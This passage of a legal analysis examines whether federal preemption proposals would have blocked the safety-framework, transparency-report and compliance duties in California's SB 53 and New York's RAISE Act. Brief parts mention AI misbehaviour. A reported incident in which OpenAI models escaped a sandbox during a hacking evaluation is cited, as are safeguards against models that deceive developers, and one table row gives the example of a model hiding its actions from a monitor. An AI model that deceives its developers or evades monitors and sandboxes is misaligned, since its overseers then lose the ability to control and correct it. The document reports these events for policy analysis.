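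Eight years later the Court retreated, in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016). Puerto Rico's public utilities could not pay their debts, and federal law barred the territory from putting them into municipal bankruptcy, so its legislature passed its own restructuring law. Funds that held the utilities' bonds sued under a Bankruptcy Code clause that stops states from imposing a restructuring on creditors who do not consent. The Court ruled for the funds, 5 to 2. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that because the Code had an express preemption clause, the Court would not "invoke any presumption against pre-emption" and would focus on the clause's plain wording.

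Thomas gave the point little more than a sentence and did not overrule *Altria*, so lower courts have had to work out how much of the presumption remains. The federal appeals courts that cover California (the Ninth Circuit) and New York (the Second Circuit) have followed *Franklin*. The Third Circuit, which covers neither state, kept the presumption for traditional state subjects in *Shuker v. Smith & Nephew* (2018). A suit for SB 53 penalties would probably begin in a California state court, and the Ninth Circuit's view of federal law does not bind state judges. California might therefore have found a court willing to apply the presumption. It would then have had to show that rules for training and releasing AI models belong to a traditional state subject. Public safety is a traditional state subject, but no state regulated catastrophic risk from AI models before the 2020s.

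### The developer's reply

A developer would have answered that both states regulate content in some detail. A large developer's framework has to cover ten topics, and SB 53 defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A page that said "we have no protocols" might not meet that definition, whatever the committee meant by "whether and how". The transparency report also has required contents. The California Legislature, like New York's, found that reporting had to be "mandatory, standardized, and objective", and standardizing reports means regulating what they contain.

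Some of the deadlines are procedural, such as the 30 or 60 days a company has to post a revised framework. But both states tie the deadline for the transparency report to the model's release, so a company cannot lawfully release a finished model without the report, and the duty to publish is in effect a condition on selling the product.

The penalties also depend on content. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document". To decide whether a document complies, the attorney general has to read it and judge whether it describes, for example, how the company sets its danger thresholds, which goes beyond checking form and filing.

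The developer's best argument is that the drafters included "documentation" in a list of things that can be substantive, so they must have thought some documentation requirements are. If a duty to publish prescribed information about catastrophic risk is not substantive, it is difficult to think of a documentation requirement that is. A state could point to a rule like the 99% one, under which the document must show that the model passed, but that rule would already be a performance requirement, so "documentation" would add nothing to the list.

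The developer has the stronger argument on frameworks and on the risk summaries in transparency reports. The state's position is stronger on minor items, such as the duty to list a model's release date and the languages it supports. These are content rules in form, but a judge who read "substantive" as "considerable" might have found them too minor to qualify. That would have mattered mostly to smaller frontier developers, whose reports need to contain only these minor items.

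The RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in June 2025 would have been harder to defend as merely a disclosure rule, because that version set a standard for the protections themselves.

### The duty to follow the framework

In both states a large developer must also implement its framework and comply with it. The company has to put people, tools and procedures in place, and do what it promised in the framework each time the occasion arises.

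SB 53's penalty section keeps the duty to comply separate from the duty to publish. Section 22757.15 lists four grounds on which the attorney general can seek a penalty. The first is failure to publish or transmit a compliant document. The others are making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about the framework, failing to report a critical safety incident, and failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". A developer could have flawless paperwork and still owe the penalty on the last ground. Calling SB 53 a documentation law, or a transparency law, leaves this part out. (The official summary at the head of the bill leaves it out too. It mentions writing, implementing and publishing a framework but not complying with it.)

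The state's one serious argument was that the developer writes its own promises, so perhaps the requirement comes from the company and the state merely holds it to its word. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995). Federal law barred states from enforcing laws related to airline rates and services. Members of a frequent-flyer program sued when the airline cut the value of miles they had already earned. The Court blocked their claims under Illinois's consumer fraud statute but let them sue for breach of contract, because the airline had set the contract's terms itself.

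But *Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014) limits that principle. Northwest had expelled a customer from its frequent-flyer program after he complained repeatedly, and he sued under a Minnesota rule that reads a duty of good faith into contracts. The Court unanimously held that federal law blocked the claim because the parties could not contract out of the duty, which meant that the state had imposed it. The framework requirement is closer to *Ginsberg* than to *Wolens*, since a large frontier developer cannot opt out of it either. The developer chooses the wording, but the state requires it to make commitments, picks the topics and collects the penalty.

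### An example: the skipped test

Suppose a developer's framework promises that before the company releases any frontier model, an outside laboratory will test whether the model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and a senior committee will review the results. The company publishes the framework in January. By June it has a new model ready, a competitor has just released one, and the laboratory needs another two weeks. The company releases the model without the test and discloses in its transparency report that no outside test took place.

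The company has broken only the duty to comply with its framework. The framework covers the ten topics and is on the website. The transparency report came out on time and describes how far outside evaluators were involved, as required. It must also summarize the assessments that the developer "conducted pursuant to" the framework, but no pathogen assessment exists, so omitting one does not breach this requirement.

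The duty to run the promised test fits best under "other requirement". Breaching it does not violate a documentation requirement, since no document is missing or defective. "Performance" is a possible label, but next to "design" the word most naturally refers to how well an AI system works, and a promise to run a test sets no standard for how well the model must do. The duty is clearly substantive, because whether the company may release the model in June depends on it.

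The duty to comply with a framework depends on what the developer wrote, so the type of requirement it falls under in the list can vary between companies and between sentences of the same framework. If a framework said that the company would never release a model that gives novices significant help with pathogens, the duty to comply would be a performance requirement. A promise to keep a filter on biology questions would make it a design requirement.

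If the transparency report had claimed that the laboratory ran the test, the company would also have broken subdivision (e), which forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. Subdivision (e) makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. There is no such exception for failing to comply, so a company that honestly misread its own promise could still owe a penalty, although the amount depends on how severe the violation was.

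The day before the release, the company might instead have deleted its promise to run the test. Read literally, SB 53 would allow this, because it gives a developer 30 days to publish and explain a change to its framework. A court might hold that a developer must comply with the published version until it publishes another. That reading would fit the law's purpose better, but the statute does not include that requirement.

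SB 53 might have survived in part if a federal ban had blocked only the duty to follow a published framework. Its provisions are severable, and the act does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". Developers would then still have had to publish frameworks, but California could not have penalized them for failing to follow what they published.

### Where each duty fits

A requirement "on" an AI model has to include a duty on its developer, because the list includes taxes and civil liability, which only a person or company can owe.

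In the moratorium, "civil liability" more likely refers to liability for harm, such as a rule that lets injured people sue AI developers for damages, than to penalties for breaking a regulation. SB 53 makes a developer liable in a civil action for breaking any of its main duties, so a company might have argued that the law imposed a civil liability requirement and so avoided the debate over "documentation". That argument is plausible but too broad, because nearly every regulation carries a civil penalty, and the other items in the moratorium's list would hardly matter if that were enough.

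The table places each duty under the closest item in the list. Confidence refers to that placement, not to the chance that a court would have blocked the duty. The duties come from SB 53 unless marked otherwise. New York's amended Act has close equivalents of the framework and transparency report duties.

| Duty | Closest listed requirement | Confidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Write a framework on ten topics** | Documentation | Medium | The framework describes a company's decisions more than a model |
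| **Publish the framework** | Documentation, or else "other requirement" | High that it is one of the two | The developer chooses most of the content |
| **Implement and comply with the framework** | "Other requirement"; design, performance or data handling for some promises | High | The developer wrote the promises |
| **Review the framework every year** | "Other requirement" | Medium | A review can end with no change, so it may not be substantive |
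| **Publish changes with a justification** | Documentation | Medium | The 30-day limit alone is procedural |
| **Publish basic facts about a new model** | Documentation | High | The facts may be too minor to be substantive |
| **Add risk summaries to that report** | Documentation | High | Very little |
| **Send the state summaries of internal-use risk** | Documentation, or else "other requirement" | Medium | The House text uses "reporting" for dealings with agencies |
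| **Make no false or misleading statements about risk** | "Other requirement" | High | It resembles ordinary fraud law |
| **Explain redactions and keep the full text** | Documentation | High | It may only be a rule of form |
| **Report critical safety incidents** | "Other requirement" | Medium | It could also count as documentation |
| **Protect employees who report dangers** | "Other requirement" | Low | It concerns employment and is unlike the other items |
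| **Keep records of tests** (RAISE, June 2025) | Documentation | High | Very little |
| **Do not deploy a model that poses an unreasonable risk** (RAISE, June 2025) | Performance | Medium | It could also be a design or "other" requirement |
| **File a company disclosure statement** (RAISE, as amended) | "Other requirement" | Low | It describes the company's owners and offices, not its models |
| **Pay a share of the oversight office's costs** (RAISE, as amended) | Fee | High | Very little |

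The employee protections are the hardest to classify because they resemble nothing else in the list. They prohibit a frontier developer from punishing staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and they require large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. SB 53 puts them in the labor code, separate from the framework duties. That placement would have helped the state treat them as a separate law.

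### Disputes over whether developers kept their promises

The first public dispute over the duty to comply began about six weeks after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the company's first launch "treated as High capability" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but treated it that way as a precaution because it could not rule it out.

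The Midas Project, the watchdog group that later complained about missing risk assessments, argued that the High rating should also have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning controls to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against their intentions. OpenAI denied breaking the law and called the framework's wording "ambiguous", according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026). The company interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that had both high cyber capability and the ability to work alone for long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that second ability.

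This resembles the skipped test, except that the two sides disagreed about what the promise was. A court would have had to interpret the framework much like a contract, and SB 53 does not say who should benefit from unclear wording. Contract law often reads an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. A judge might do the same here, since otherwise a vague framework would be the safest kind to publish. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* objects that companies write the standards others use to grade them, and reports a pattern of major developers not keeping commitments that get in the way of a release. The group campaigns on the issue, and the GPT-5.3-Codex case is weaker evidence of such a pattern than a plain broken promise would be.

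The Midas Project's two accusations against OpenAI also fall under different items in the moratorium's list. In February, it accused OpenAI of releasing a model without certain controls. A state that sued over the missing controls would have been enforcing something close to a design requirement, even though the rule came from the company's own document. The later accusation was that OpenAI had not published certain assessments, which is a failure of documentation.

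After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented these same safeguards, which protect against misalignment in models used widely inside the company. If OpenAI's published SB 53 framework included those safeguards, not implementing them would have been a compliance failure, whether or not anyone outside the company was harmed.

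That possibility matters because the duty to report incidents probably did not cover the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute's exclusion is narrower. It covers one type of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, and only when the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so a regulator could have argued that the exclusion did not apply. The regulator would still have had to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

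Two lawsuits followed in November 2026. In the first, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names only that general California statute in its title. The groups could not have sued for SB 53's penalties, because only the attorney general can collect them. They first argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they do not fully understand. This argument challenges the adequacy of the companies' safety measures, for which SB 53 sets no standard.

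California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have used SB 53 when he sued OpenAI on 16 November, but the caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance. The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, along with restitution, surrender of profits and court orders to stop the alleged practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). So on its face the suit does not seek SB 53 penalties. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices and California courts let plaintiffs base such a claim on a breach of another statute.

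Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public about its safeguards while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is very close to alleging a breach of the duty to comply. Under SB 53, he would have had to show that OpenAI broke a promise in its frontier AI framework, because breaking another internal policy does not count. A claim of deceptive business practice can rest on any public assurance that misled people. The older law behind that claim also lets a court order the company to change how it tests its models, a remedy that SB 53's penalty section does not mention.

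## Whether any exception would have saved the publication duties

If a court had held that the duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports were substantive requirements of the listed kind, California and New York would have needed one of the exceptions in the rule of construction. Neither law, as enacted, fits any of them. A state could have qualified for the criminal-penalty exception by amending its law, and might have qualified for the exception for generally applicable laws by passing a much broader statute instead. If a court had read the paragraph's "and" literally, only the criminal-penalty clause could have applied on its own.

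### Transparency as a way of easing AI adoption

The first exception in the US House of Representatives' *HR 1* covers laws whose "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal impediments to AI or to "facilitate the deployment or operation" of it. A state could have argued that people adopt technology they trust, and trust AI more when its developers publish their safety measures.

Both legislatures provided some support for this argument. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, includes findings that public trust in AI "would significantly benefit from access to information" and that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats both almost word for word. The Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing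 California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) described the law as "helping build public trust while also continuing to spur innovation".

Two other parts of SB 53 would have helped California more than these statements. One creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power. The other blocks city and county rules, adopted in 2025 or later, on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which is a fairly literal way to "remove legal impediments". New York's amended Act has neither part.

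But the exception depends on a law's primary purpose, and the findings indicate that this was safety for both laws. California's legislature wanted to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks and harms" from the most advanced systems, and declared that the act "aims to address" potential catastrophic risk. New York's legislature also expressed concern about catastrophic risk. Both legislatures cited trust as a benefit of transparency, and a judge would have had trouble calling it the main reason for either law.

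The state would also have had to prove the effect. The transparency report's most direct effect on deployment is to add a step before release. Any gain in trust comes later and depends on what is in the report. A hospital may decide not to buy a model after reading that it came close to giving dangerous help with pathogens. The state could not have relied on CalCompute instead, since that part of the act becomes operative only if the legislature funds it.

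The trust argument is also too broad. Crash tests make people more willing to buy cars, and a state could defend almost any AI safety rule in the same way, including a strict design standard. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a contributor to Hendrix, thought the moratorium would spare rules that help deployment but block rules requiring accuracy or robust design. If building trust were enough for an exception, the accuracy and design rules would qualify too, and the moratorium would cover little.

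The exception also covers laws that mainly streamline "reporting procedures". Both states let a company put its transparency report in a system card it would publish anyway, which saves some duplication. However, this only makes it easier to meet a new requirement that the same law imposes, so on balance neither law streamlines reporting.

### Requirements that come from federal law

The next exception covers a requirement "imposed under Federal law". In 2025 no federal statute required AI developers to publish safety frameworks or transparency reports. The closest precedent was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which directed companies training models above 10^26 operations to report safety test results to the federal government. The order did not require them to publish those results, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

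A voluntary federal standard would not have saved the publication duties. The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a risk management framework for AI, but no company has to use it, so it does not "impose" a requirement. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their own frameworks. Federal guidance can therefore influence what they write, but California law requires them to write it.

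Company pledges fail for the same reason. In July 2023 several leading developers promised the White House that they would publish reports on their models' capabilities and limitations. A company that broke this promise might have faced a federal complaint for deceiving consumers, depending on what it had told them. Federal law would then have punished the deception, but it would not have required the company to make the pledge or publish a report.

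The incident-reporting rules in both states can make even federal guidance binding. Each state may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict as its own. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document satisfies the state's incident-reporting duty by meeting those standards, and violates state law if it fails to meet them. Neither state offers this option for frameworks or transparency reports. Even if they did, state law would have made the guidance document mandatory, so the requirement would still not have been "imposed under Federal law".

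#### If Congress had acted later

The R Street Institute pointed out that the moratorium left Congress free to pass AI laws during the ten years. If Congress had passed a law in 2028 requiring every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, California's attorney general might then have been able to enforce the matching duty in SB 53. The legislature would not have had to pass that duty again, because the moratorium would have left the statute on the books.

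The answer depends on what "imposed under Federal law" means when the requirement appears in a state law. On a strict reading, the phrase covers only requirements a state imposes while carrying out a federal program, such as when a state agency issues permits under a federal environmental statute. On a broader reading, it also covers a state duty that duplicates a federal one.

Some precedent supports letting states enforce duties that duplicate federal ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court considered a federal law that barred state requirements for medical devices "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court allowed an injured patient to pursue state-law claims based on duties that matched federal requirements. But that statute's wording lends itself to comparing state and federal duties, while the moratorium's wording concerns where a requirement comes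 from, which favors the strict reading.

Even on the generous reading, California could have enforced only the duties that the federal law also imposed. If the federal law had required a framework but no explanation of changes to it, the moratorium would still have blocked California's duty to publish a justification within 30 days. Congress could also have settled the question by writing a new preemption clause into the 2028 law.

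### Generally applicable laws

The exception for generally applicable laws, which supporters of the moratorium cited most often, does not fit a law written for frontier developers. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that a court would probably not consider SB 53 generally applicable, because it imposes new requirements specifically on AI companies. The same reasoning applies to the RAISE Act.

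Bullock warns that experts hardly agree on what the phrase means beyond clear cases like these. Tennessee's ELVIS Act prohibits copying an artist's voice without permission by any technological means, but legislators passed it in 2024 because AI had made such copying much better. A court could focus on the law's neutral wording or on its obvious target, AI. The institute found no case that helps much in answering the question, and Bullock expects different courts to reach different answers.

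Haykel had the same difficulty with a Maine law that restricts how public bodies use facial surveillance. A court might treat the law as a neutral rule about all facial recognition, but facial recognition overlaps so heavily with AI that the law might in effect regulate only AI.

The House text adds a second test, under which the requirement must apply "in the same manner" to non-AI models and systems that "provide comparable functions". Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports objected, in the comments that Hendrix collected, that much of what AI does has no earlier equivalent, and that courts would have to decide what happens in those cases. Brody (2025) is more definite, stating in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* that the exception does not apply where no equivalent exists outside the covered technologies.

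This test is stricter than some of the moratorium's supporters seem to have realized. Frazier and Thierer advised states to write neutral laws, and suggested that a state worried about AI discrimination in lending could strengthen its rules for "all automated decision-making systems". But the moratorium also covers automated decision systems, including ordinary statistical models that score applicants. A law limited to such systems would have applied only to technology that the moratorium protected. To have a real chance, the state would have needed a rule for all lending decisions, including those people make without software. A developer could still have objected that a loan officer is not a "model" or "system".

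#### A redrafted law for all hazardous technology

A state determined to keep its publication duties could have tried a much broader law. It might have required every large operator of a technology that could kill more than fifty people in one incident to write, publish and follow a safety plan. The operator would also have had to publish a safety report before putting a new or substantially changed version into service. The law would have covered chemical plants, large dams, laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and frontier AI developers, without mentioning AI.

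Most of SB 53's framework topics translate into general terms:

| Topic in SB 53 | General wording | At a chemical plant | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability thresholds** | When the technology becomes dangerous enough to need extra controls | Tons of chlorine stored on site | A model gives expert help with a pathogen |
| **Security of model weights** | How the operator protects anything dangerous to steal | Fences and locked tanks | Encryption and restricted access |
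| **Third-party assessment** | How outsiders check the risks and controls | An independent engineer inspects the valves | An outside laboratory tests the model |
| **A model getting around oversight** | How the operator finds out that a safety control has failed | A pressure alarm stops working | A model hides its actions from a monitor |

The state could argue that this law is generally applicable, since most of the businesses it covers have nothing to do with AI. That argument would weaken if the state exempted every industry that already files safety plans under other laws. Many chemical plants prepare federal risk management plans, and dams often have emergency plans. If the exemptions left AI developers as the only companies with anything new to do, a judge might conclude that the law included other industries only to disguise its focus on AI.

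The bigger obstacle is the phrase "comparable functions". A chemical plant and a frontier model might both cause a disaster, but the plant makes chlorine and the model writes text and computer code. The exception depends on what systems do, not how dangerous they are, so the comparison with a chemical plant does not help the state.

The state could have argued that if no comparable non-AI system exists, it has treated all such systems the same, because there are none to treat differently. This is logically valid but a weak reading of the statute, because the text requires the state to actually impose the duty on comparable systems. The argument would not have saved SB 53 anyway, because that law must first count as generally applicable.

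The state could redraft the law more narrowly to require safety plans from everyone who supplies software that can break into computers. Security firms already sell tools that test networks by running known attacks, and some of these tools work without AI, which would provide a closer comparison. Such a law might pass the comparable functions test for cyberattacks, but it would no longer cover biological weapons or loss of control. It would also burden many small security firms, and California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

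Even those security tools might not count as comparisons. Many of them rank weaknesses by severity so that engineers can decide what to fix first. A tool that uses data analytics to issue a score and influence a human decision fits the moratorium's definition of an automated decision system, which would disqualify it. Brody reads the definition as covering any meaningful use of a computer. That reading is probably too broad, but the more technology the moratorium covers, the fewer systems remain for a state to compare with AI.

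A court that applied "comparable functions" literally would therefore probably have struck down the redrafted hazardous technology law, but one that thought Congress wanted only to stop states from singling out AI might have upheld it.

### New York's charge on developers

Even if a state had persuaded a court that its publication duties were not listed requirements, it could still have lost the exemption under the fee condition by charging AI companies improperly. SB 53 charges developers nothing, so California would have met that condition.

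New York's amended RAISE Act makes large frontier developers cover the cost of administering it, through payments the New York State Senate calls "pro rata shares". The oversight office can collect unpaid amounts and can separately fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file or correct its disclosure statement.

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, neither the earlier versions of the RAISE Act nor California's law included the charge. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would therefore have satisfied the fee condition.

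The fee condition allows a reasonable, cost-based charge. New York's charge is cost-based, because the department may collect only what it spends to administer the Act. Whether it is reasonable depends on the amounts. If the office cost $6 million a year and six companies registered, equal shares would be $1 million each. The Act does not specify how to calculate the shares, so the department could instead base them on revenue, for example.

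The charge fails the condition's other test, equal treatment with comparable non-AI systems, because only frontier AI developers pay it. New York could have pointed out that its financial regulator also bills banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them. That precedent makes the charge look ordinary, but it doesn't satisfy the test, because a bank is not a system that does what a frontier model does.

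New York could have argued that an "assessment" is not a "fee". The argument is weak because lawyers usually call a payment that covers a regulator's costs a regulatory fee. Calling the assessment a tax would have avoided the fee condition, but the list of requirements also includes "taxation".

If a court applied the conditions to the RAISE Act as a whole, the charge could have made the publication duties unenforceable too. If the court applied them to each provision separately, New York would have lost only the charge. The legislature could have avoided the risk by repealing the charge and paying for the office out of general state revenue.

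### Turning the duty into a crime

The last exception protects any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". Neither state's publication duties qualify, because both laws enforce them only with civil penalties.

The exception was probably meant for laws against things like fraud and sexual images made with AI. In her list of affected laws on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, Cantwell acknowledged that states could still enforce criminal penalties for distributing such images. Brody, who thought the other exceptions hardly worked, considered this one clear. But its wording doesn't limit it to traditional crimes, so a state could have used it for a publication duty.

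California could have added one sentence to SB 53: "A large frontier developer that knowingly fails to publish a frontier AI framework is guilty of a misdemeanor." If a company then refused to publish a framework, a prosecutor could have charged it despite the moratorium and sought a fine.

How much else this sentence would have saved depends on "to the extent that":

- If the phrase protects the whole provision once any violation of it is a crime, the attorney general could also have sued for the civil penalty.
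- If it protects only violations that are crimes, the attorney general could have sued a company that knowingly refused to publish, but not one that had missed the duty by mistake.
- If it protects only criminal enforcement, the state could have prosecuted the company but not sued it.

The second reading is closest to the text, which ties the protection to "the violation" that carries the penalty. The third also has some support, because a civil suit does not enforce a criminal penalty.

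A criminal penalty for failing to publish a safety framework would not clearly have protected the duty to comply with it, although SB 53 puts both duties in one sentence. The legislature could have protected both by making it a crime to violate any part of that sentence, and a company that broke its own safety promises would then have committed an offense.

The House text sets no minimum penalty, so a small fine might have been enough. California law classes even infractions, which carry no jail time, as "crimes and public offenses". New York does not count its lowest category of offense, called a violation, as a crime, so making nonpublication a misdemeanor would have been safer there.

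Prosecution has practical drawbacks. The state must prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, and courts may resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The criminal route would therefore have worked best against a company that published no framework, which is easy to prove from its website. It would have worked less well against a company that published a vague one, because it is much harder to prove that a framework fails New York's requirement to describe "in detail" how the company handles its danger thresholds.

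The criminal-penalty exception would also have created an odd incentive, since a state could have kept a law with criminal penalties while the moratorium blocked a milder version. California's legislators had instead made SB 53 milder by lowering its maximum civil penalty. The Senate's June 2025 text dropped the exception, as Haykel noted, so states could have used it only under the House version.

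## How other federal proposals treat publication duties

After the House vote, members of Congress tried other ways of limiting state AI laws. To compare these proposals, suppose a large frontier developer has published no safety framework, and California's attorney general wants to sue under SB 53. Whether the suit could go ahead depends on how each proposal describes the state laws it displaces. If a proposal would block the suit, it also matters whether federal law would still require the company to publish a framework.

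None of these proposals had become law as of December 2026. President Trump's December 2025 executive order would not have stopped the suit either, because a president cannot suspend a state law by order.

### The Senate's funding condition

The Senate's versions of June 2025 kept the House's list of requirements, including "documentation", but made the ban a condition of federal broadband money. California could have turned the money down and sued a developer. If it had accepted the money, the developer could probably have asked a court to stop the suit, since Arnold and Bullock expected companies to be able to enforce the ban themselves.

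Senators never settled how much money was at stake, which would have determined how hard it was for a state to refuse. An equal split of the $500 million fund would have given each of the fifty states $10 million, and California might well have given that up to keep its law. An equal share of the $42 billion that Cantwell thought was at risk would have been $840 million. Real shares would not have been equal, but a large state can do without $10 million much more easily than $840 million.

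The 29 June Senate version shortened the pause from ten years to five, so a state that took the money could have resumed enforcing publication duties around 2030. It also exempted generally applicable laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That condition made no difference to laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which single out AI. The Senate versions created no federal duty to publish, so in a state that accepted the money, the public would have seen only what companies chose to release.

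In September 2025, the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act proposed another temporary moratorium. The main House drafts of 2026 offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption.

### A ban on regulating model development

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists greater uniformity among the reasons they gave for it.

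*The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) would provide that, for three years, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Its preemption clause does not list forbidden requirements. The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training it and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds for release. States could still enforce laws of general applicability and laws on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model.

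SB 53's framework duty would probably have fallen under this ban. A framework mostly describes what a company does before release, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and deciding whether to deploy. California could have argued that posting a document online is neither training nor testing, but SB 53 also requires the company to implement the framework. Requiring a company to carry out the tests it promised is hard to describe as anything other than regulating development.

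The transparency report is a closer case, because a developer must publish it before or at the same time as it deploys the model. California could have argued that publication on launch day was an activity "occurring upon" deployment. The developer would have answered that the risk summaries describe work it did months earlier. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* raised the broader problem of where to draw the line between development and deployment.

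Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law does as well as what it says. The main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law stopped states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and California had instead banned the sale of certain meat. The Supreme Court treated the sales ban as a command to slaughterhouses and struck it down. Under that approach, a state could not have saved a rule about development by calling it a rule about release.

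#### "Preempted" and "federalized"

Trahan's office published a document explaining which laws the draft would affect. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, the document listed AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries, and part of SB 942 among the laws that would be preempted. It described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized".

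The bill makes no such distinction, as Roll Call pointed out. California's attorney general could not have enforced AB 2013 or SB 53 during the three years. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a federal duty on developers with more than $500 million in revenue to "write, implement, comply with, and publicly post" a framework, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. State attorneys general could have sued over violations, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. So in the example, California could have brought a similar suit under federal law in place of its SB 53 suit, but would have had no comparable replacement for AB 2013.

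Bullock found that parts of the federal transparency section copied SB 53 almost word for word. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted, however, that the draft added a revenue threshold to the definition of "frontier developer". That would presumably have excused the smallest developers from the basic transparency report that state law requires of them.

The draft also uses the word "documentation", though not in its preemption clause. Section 123 directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology to design a voluntary template for "documentation to accompany artificial intelligence models". The suggested entries include a model's release date and the languages it supports, both of which SB 53 requires in a transparency report. Congressional drafters therefore used "documentation" here for plain facts about a model that anyone might read, which fits the broad reading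 of the word. The template is weaker support for applying that reading to safety frameworks, because it has no entry for how a company manages risk. The draft is also a later and different bill, so it can't show what the House meant in May 2025.

#### Objections to the draft

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that existing state AI laws would change from a minimum to a "federal ceiling", which would stop states from responding to new harms, Roll Call reported. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the focus on catastrophic risk but thought it did not justify preventing states from passing their own safeguards. Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice broadly supported the effort but worried that audits and data sharing would expose trade secrets. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according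 to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

Bullock made the most detailed objection. Bullock considered the federal safety rules the best yet proposed, but thought the preemption clause reached so far beyond them that the draft would do more harm than good. The clause would almost certainly have blocked a Texas ban on developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material, for example. It might also have blocked state rules for chatbots that children use, if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they train a model. The draft had no federal rules on child safety to replace them.

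That objection is strong against the draft as a whole but much weaker against its publication duties, because the federal version was close to what it replaced. Bullock accepted this, calling it "a very reasonable compromise" to replace state transparency, auditing and incident-reporting laws with robust federal ones.

### The FRONTIER Act's ban on "new" disclosure duties

The sponsors rewrote the draft over seven weeks and introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill on 23 July 2026. The preemption section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) identifies the state laws it displaces by three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Disclosure expressly includes telling the public about the "policies, procedures, frameworks, or practices" a developer uses to manage catastrophic risk. States may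 not "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas.

This clause is aimed at publication duties, so nobody would have to argue about whether a published framework is documentation. It again uses the word "substantive," but a state would gain little by arguing that its disclosure duties are not substantive. A court that accepted that argument for disclosure duties as a class would leave the clause's first subject with almost no effect.

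#### What "new" means

The bill does not define "new". On the most natural reading, an obligation is new if a state creates it after the federal law takes effect. SB 53 is already in force and the RAISE Act soon will be, so the states might be able to keep enforcing both.

Alternatively, "new" could mean beyond the federal duties. California could then enforce its duty to publish a framework, because federal law would also require one. It could not enforce a requirement that the framework cover topics missing from the federal list.

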